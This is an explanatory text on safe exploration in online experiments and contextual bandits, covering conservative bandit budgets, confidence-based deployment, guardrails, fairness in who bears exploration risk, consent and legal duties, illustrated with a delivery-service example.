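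A guardrail metric is a measure of harm, such as the share of late orders, that stops the experiment when it crosses a set limit. The operator has to calculate it on the randomised slice rather than all traffic. Suppose 80% of orders normally arrive on time, and the experiment stops if this share falls by 1%, to 79.2%. If every order in a 0.5% slice is late, the share for all traffic is still 79.6%, and the experiment continues.

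Frequent checks raise the risk of a false alarm. A setting with no effect has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly harmful in one test at the usual 5% level. If the service runs that test after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first alarm, the chance rises to about 10%. Stricter thresholds for the early checks reduce this risk, but they also let real harm continue for longer. After a false alarm, the logged data make a harmless setting look bad, and the service will keep underrating that setting unless it tries the setting again.

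Rollback returns all traffic to the production setting. This prevents new bad decisions but does not bring back couriers who are already across town, so the first rounds after a rollback can go badly too. Rollback also makes long runs of unusual decisions even scarcer in the logged data. If the service rolls back after one bad hour at 1.2, the data won't show whether the couriers would have adjusted by the second hour.

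### Exploring from an earned surplus

The limits so far are fixed numbers. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, propose one that depends on the system's results. Their fictional company can't afford to be more than 10% below its normal revenue at any time, because it needs the cash to operate. Let μ₀ be the average reward of the default action and α the permitted loss. After every round t, the total expected reward must satisfy

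μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α) μ₀ t,

where μ(aₛ) is the average reward of the action in round s. The difference between the two sides is the budget. Each round of the default action adds αμ₀ to it, and the system can spend this surplus on exploration.

Conservative UCB starts from a standard method that picks the action with the highest plausible reward. Before using that action, it calculates the budget under pessimistic estimates of every uncertain reward. It uses the action if the budget would stay at zero or above, and otherwise uses the default.

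In the paper's simulations, the default earns 0.5 per round, and one of them sets α at 0.1. The system must therefore average at least 0.45, and each default round adds 0.05 to the budget. An action with no record might earn nothing, so trying it could cost 0.45:

| Rounds | Action | Change in budget, at worst | Budget afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | Default | +0.05 each | 0.45 |
| 10 | Untried | −0.45 | 0 |
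| 11 to 19 | Default | +0.05 each | 0.45 |
| 20 | Untried | −0.45 | 0 |

The share of rounds in which the system explores at first equals α, the permitted loss. This is one round in ten when α is 10% and would be one in a hundred if α were 1%.

Exploration speeds up as evidence arrives. In the simulations, one alternative earns 0.6 and three others earn 0.4. With the simpler of the paper's two confidence formulas and a horizon of 10,000 rounds, the algorithm's pessimistic estimate of the good action's reward stays at zero until the action has been tried about 140 times. As the estimate then rises, the algorithm applies the new value to all the earlier trials too. Once the estimate passes 0.45, after about 3,100 trials, using the action no longer reduces the budget.

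The main theorem shows that, for n rounds and K alternatives, the regret is at most on the order of

√(nKL) + KL / (αμ₀),

where L grows only logarithmically with n. The first term is what the standard method loses without any limit, and the second is the price of the limit. Since the second term hardly grows with time, a system that runs for long enough loses little by being careful. Cutting α from 10% to 1% makes this term ten times as large.

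A simpler plan would use only the default until the surplus could cover the worst possible losses, then explore freely. This multiplies the main term by about 1/(αμ₀), or 20 in the example. Wu, Shariff and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the additive loss in the worst case, apart from the logarithmic factor, even if the limit applies only to the final total. In practice, a limit that applies at every moment leads to larger losses because it prevents early exploration.

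*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the rule to decisions that depend on context, with the company's existing strategy as the baseline.

### Waiting for evidence before deployment

Another approach is to keep a new policy away from users until the logged data show it is better. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, train a new policy on the deployed policy's records and calculate a confidence interval for each policy's performance. The new policy replaces the old one only when the lower limit of its interval reaches the upper limit of the old policy's.

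Suppose the delivery service estimates that 80% of rounds are on time under the old policy, give or take 1 point, and 83% under the new one, give or take 3. The new policy's lower limit is 80%, below the old policy's upper limit of 81%, so the service waits. With four times as many records, both margins halve. The new policy's lower limit is then 81.5%, above the old policy's upper limit of 80.5%, so the service deploys the new policy.

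A narrow log makes this wait very long, because one part of the paper's margin is proportional to the largest possible reward divided by the smallest propensity. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the smallest propensity is 1%, the log needs about 86,000 records before that part alone falls to 1 percentage point. If the smallest propensity is 0.1%, the log needs about 860,000.

Jagerman and colleagues tested the method on three text classification data sets and three sets of search rankings with simulated clicks. It never performed worse than the baseline. With fairly reliable clicks, the final rankings were as good as those of a method that learned by exploring freely. When clicks were almost random, the method never deployed a new policy. On one data set this was justified, because the freely exploring method did worse than the baseline at first. On the other two, the freely exploring method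 improved on the baseline, while the cautious method stayed at the baseline's level.

A version that compares the estimates without confidence intervals, much like ordinary industry practice, lacks the safety guarantee they provide, but it was also safe in every test and usually faster. On a set of handwritten digits, it gained about 342,000 correct answers over the baseline in a million rounds, compared with about 338,000 for the cautious version.

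The guarantee is also limited because its 90% chance of avoiding a worse policy applies to any one check, and the algorithm checks after every record. In *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025) point out that such confidence intervals are valid only if the policy is independent of the records used to judge it. They therefore split their log in two, whereas the earlier algorithm trains and checks on the same records.

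One method for handling new items, such as songs released after the log ends, first trains a policy while keeping the lower limit on its value above a threshold, for example 95% of the production policy's value. The estimate treats new items as earning nothing, because the log has no outcomes for them. In simulated film recommendations, the resulting policy never fell below the threshold, but it hardly ever recommended a new film.

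The proposed remedy, DEPSUE, spreads exploration over several deployments and applies the threshold to their average value so far. If the first policy achieves 105% of the production value, the second needs a guarantee of only 85% to keep the average at 95%. Conservative bandits also use earlier surplus to allow exploration, but DEPSUE uses it for a whole policy at a time.

They then tested DEPSUE on a task of labelling Wikipedia pages with 10,000 labels, of which the production policy never used 2,000. The values below are relative to the production policy:

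| Method | Value, poor production policy | Share of new labels | Value, near-optimal production policy | Share of new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL-based learning | 0.843 | 28.4% | 0.592 | 30.1% |
| Random new label in 5% of decisions | 0.992 | 5.0% | 0.978 | 5.0% |
| DEPSUE, one deployment | 1.094 | 9.1% | 1.038 | 1.1% |
| DEPSUE, five deployments | 1.032 | 10.8% | 0.968 | 2.4% |

The CQL-based method fell below the threshold in all 30 runs with each production policy, so building caution into the learning algorithm did not protect users here. DEPSUE did well when the production policy was poor, because its gains on known labels offset the losses from trying new ones. When the production policy was near-optimal, there was little left to gain, and DEPSUE with five deployments tried new labels half as often as random exploration. It also fell below the threshold in 2 of 30 runs, while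 random exploration never did. For a service that already works well, randomising a small share of traffic may therefore be simpler and more informative.

### Harm that an average can hide

A limit on the running total allows earlier successes to offset later failures. Suppose 80% of the delivery service's rounds are normally on time and the rule permits a 1% loss relative to that baseline. After a million normal rounds, the service has 8,000 more on-time rounds than the rule requires. It could then run about 10,100 consecutive rounds with every order late and still satisfy the rule, although the customers in those rounds would not benefit from the earlier surplus.

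Several later papers tighten the rule. The original algorithm applies its limit to expected reward, so the actual total can still fall below the limit by chance. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards the system actually receives, for uses such as health care and investment. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) applies it separately to each session, and its review of earlier work describes a stricter limit that requires every action to be safe. Under that stricter limit, the delivery service could not build up a surplus over a year and use it up in one night. It would also explore less, because an action with no record can rarely meet the condition.

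None of these rules deals well with rare, severe harm. If 100,000 exploratory rounds pass without a courier accident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per 100,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. A guardrail based on accident counts would respond only after somebody was hurt, so the operator has to exclude dangerous actions beforehand, using knowledge from outside the log.

Irreversible harm is a problem even when it is common enough to measure. A budget relies on later gains making up for earlier losses, and they can't if the customer has left. Sequential decisions make this worse. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that going back to the baseline policy may not rebuild the budget immediately, and that a system can satisfy the average limit and still perform poorly, depending on where it starts and what happens along the way. If every courier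 is out with a single order, going back to 1.0 won't make the next orders arrive on time.

A large loss for a small group can also have little effect on the average. Suppose 2% of customers live across a bridge, and a new setting cuts their on-time share from 80% to 50% without affecting anyone else. The overall share falls to 79.4%, still above the limit of 79.2%. A separate guardrail for each district would detect the loss, but only after the district had produced enough records. With many small districts, the service must accept either more false alarms or slower detection.

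### Who does the exploring

*Exploring or Exploiting?* (Bird, Barocas and colleagues, 2016) applies three principles of research ethics to systems that experiment autonomously. Respect for persons means protecting users' autonomy, beneficence means minimising their risk, and justice means distributing that risk fairly. In a conventional A/B test, an engineer chooses the settings and the shares of traffic beforehand. An autonomous system can keep changing who gets an uncertain action, so one group may take more of the risk without anyone having decided that it should. Bird and colleagues consider these ethical questions urgent because large populations depend on services such as transport and health care.

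Minimising the total loss from exploration can put the whole burden on one group. In an example from *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021), two groups share an action that is worse than the alternative each already has, but the system can learn this only by trying it. Suppose the action earns 0.5 per trial, while group A's alternative earns 0.6 and group B's earns 0.8. If the system needs 1,000 trials, group A would lose 100 by doing them all, and group B would lose 300. Using only group A gives the smallest total loss, and group B gets the knowledge without losing anything. An even split would bring the total loss to 200, of which group B would bear 150.

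An operator that minimises lost revenue might experiment mainly on customers who spend little. Joh (2025) describes a harsher case in policing. She argues that new surveillance tools are uncontrolled experiments on people, that police often adopt them in low-income communities of colour, and that they often work poorly. Because these experiments have no proper comparison, they may put people at risk without producing reliable knowledge.

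Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2018), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, measure how much a learner gains by letting others explore. They consider diners choosing among restaurants. A diner who relies only on her own visits must keep trying the alternatives occasionally, and her total loss grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of time. If a second diner can see the first one's choices and experiences, his total loss can stay below a constant, however long he continues. In some cases he needs to see only her choices, because a diner who learns well ends up going mostly to the best restaurant.

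Customers in a fixed randomised slice do the exploring, and everyone else can free ride on the results. When preferences differ, Jung and colleagues guarantee a free rider constant loss only if his preferences can be expressed as a combination of other people's, with modest weights. He must also know the others' preferences and results. A customer with unusual needs therefore gains less from other people's exploration, so leaving such customers out of the slice may not help them.

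The presence of other users can increase how much a minority has to explore. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a navigation app and two bridges. The majority, 95% of drivers, can use only the top bridge. Most minority drivers can use only the bottom bridge, but 5% of the minority can use either.

A standard algorithm favours the option it has less data on. With everyone in the system, it has more data on the top bridge, so it tends to send drivers who have a choice over the bottom one. With only the minority in the system, it would have more data on the bottom bridge and tend to send those drivers over the top. The majority's presence therefore hurts the drivers who have a choice if the top bridge is faster, and helps them if the bottom bridge is faster. Raghavan and colleagues prove that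 no algorithm can always come close to the better of the two results.

The proof is about how losses grow, and the losses in the example are small. With a million drivers, the bridges differ by only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. About 2,500 drivers have a choice, so together they lose at most about 2.5. The example shows that adding data can hurt a group, but not that the harm is large in real services.

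The effect almost disappears if the available options vary enough by chance from user to user. A greedy algorithm then does nearly as well for the minority as any other algorithm, whether or not the majority is present. This result assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features with the same weights for every action, so each record also provides information about actions the system did not take. The delivery service could apply this result to an untried multiplier only by assuming, again, that outcomes follow a straight line.

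### Consent

Most users of online services don't know when they are in an experiment. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that social media platforms do not ask for consent to A/B tests and that participants have no protections as research subjects. It describes the risk as usually minimal, because most tests compare versions of a message. When a test involves a sensitive topic or possible deception, it recommends a setting where researchers can ask for consent or explain the experiment afterwards. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* is more critical, contrasting the ethical codes that followed abusive medical experiments with social media and AI companies that test people constantly without institutional checks.

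Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, question whether experiments deserve more suspicion than ordinary decisions. A company that gives everyone an untested policy doesn't ask for consent either. In 16 studies, they asked 5,873 people to rate a decision to use policy A, to use policy B, or to compare the two in a randomised test. In a scenario about retirement plans, 19% objected to each policy and 37% to the test. The pattern appeared in most of the areas they studied, but not for basic income. In the four studies with analysed written comments, 18% of those who rated a test complained about missing consent or notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who rated a single policy.

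Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offer a simpler explanation for people's apparent aversion to experiments. They imagine an experiment that gives people a dessert with either milk or peanuts. If 30% can't have milk and a different 30% can't have peanuts, each dessert is unacceptable to 30%, but the experiment is unacceptable to 60%, even if none of them dislikes experiments. The critics argue that an experiment should therefore be compared with each person's less preferred policy. Participants in the original studies had each rated only one option, so the critics estimated the rating of the less preferred policy by pairing ratings from different people. Across seven scenarios, the experiments scored 3.48 out of 5 and the less preferred policies 3.44, so the aversion disappeared.

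In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) asked each of 1,955 participants about two policies and a test comparing them. In four of five scenarios, participants on average rated the test below even their own less preferred policy. About 24% objected to the test but to neither policy. Although 44% ranked the test last, 37% ranked it first.

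Researchers still dispute how widely this applies. Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes a later study by Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis, who concluded that the aversion is neither robust nor general. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the study's direct replication reproduced the original result exactly, and that the effect was missing only after Mazar and her colleagues changed the scenarios and the questions. Most plausibly, some people do dislike experiments as such, and how many do depends a lot on how the experiment is described.

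Meyer and colleagues' argument covers exploratory traffic only when an operator could reasonably give either of the two policies to everyone. If the delivery service would be willing to use either 1.0 or 1.1 everywhere, a random choice between them treats nobody worse than an ordinary management decision would. But exploration often includes settings that the operator expects to be worse and would never use for everyone. A customer who objects to getting one of those is objecting to the setting itself, and Meyer and colleagues accept that many ethicists would reject a trial with a treatment already known to be inferior.

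### Legal duties

In the United States, the main federal rules on human research, known as the Common Rule, cover research that a federal agency conducts or funds, so they normally do not apply to a company that tests dispatch settings with its own money. Meyer and colleagues note that even in hospitals, studies like their safety checklist example often count as quality improvement, which exempts them from federal requirements for ethics review and consent. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* adds that evaluating a minor change in care may not count as research just because the evaluation is randomised.

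Studies run with a university can undergo ethics review without asking users for consent. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* used Meta's testing tool to compare vaccination messages in six countries. The ethics board at the University of Texas at Austin approved the study as exempt, and the researchers did not seek informed consent. The stated reason was that Meta handled all contact with users and gave the researchers only aggregate figures. That protects users' privacy, but it doesn't affect whether a message could harm the people who saw it.

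Other laws apply to a decision whether or not the system makes it at random. The operator therefore has to exclude from exploration any action it could not lawfully choose on purpose, such as setting a discriminatory price or an unsafe delivery deadline.
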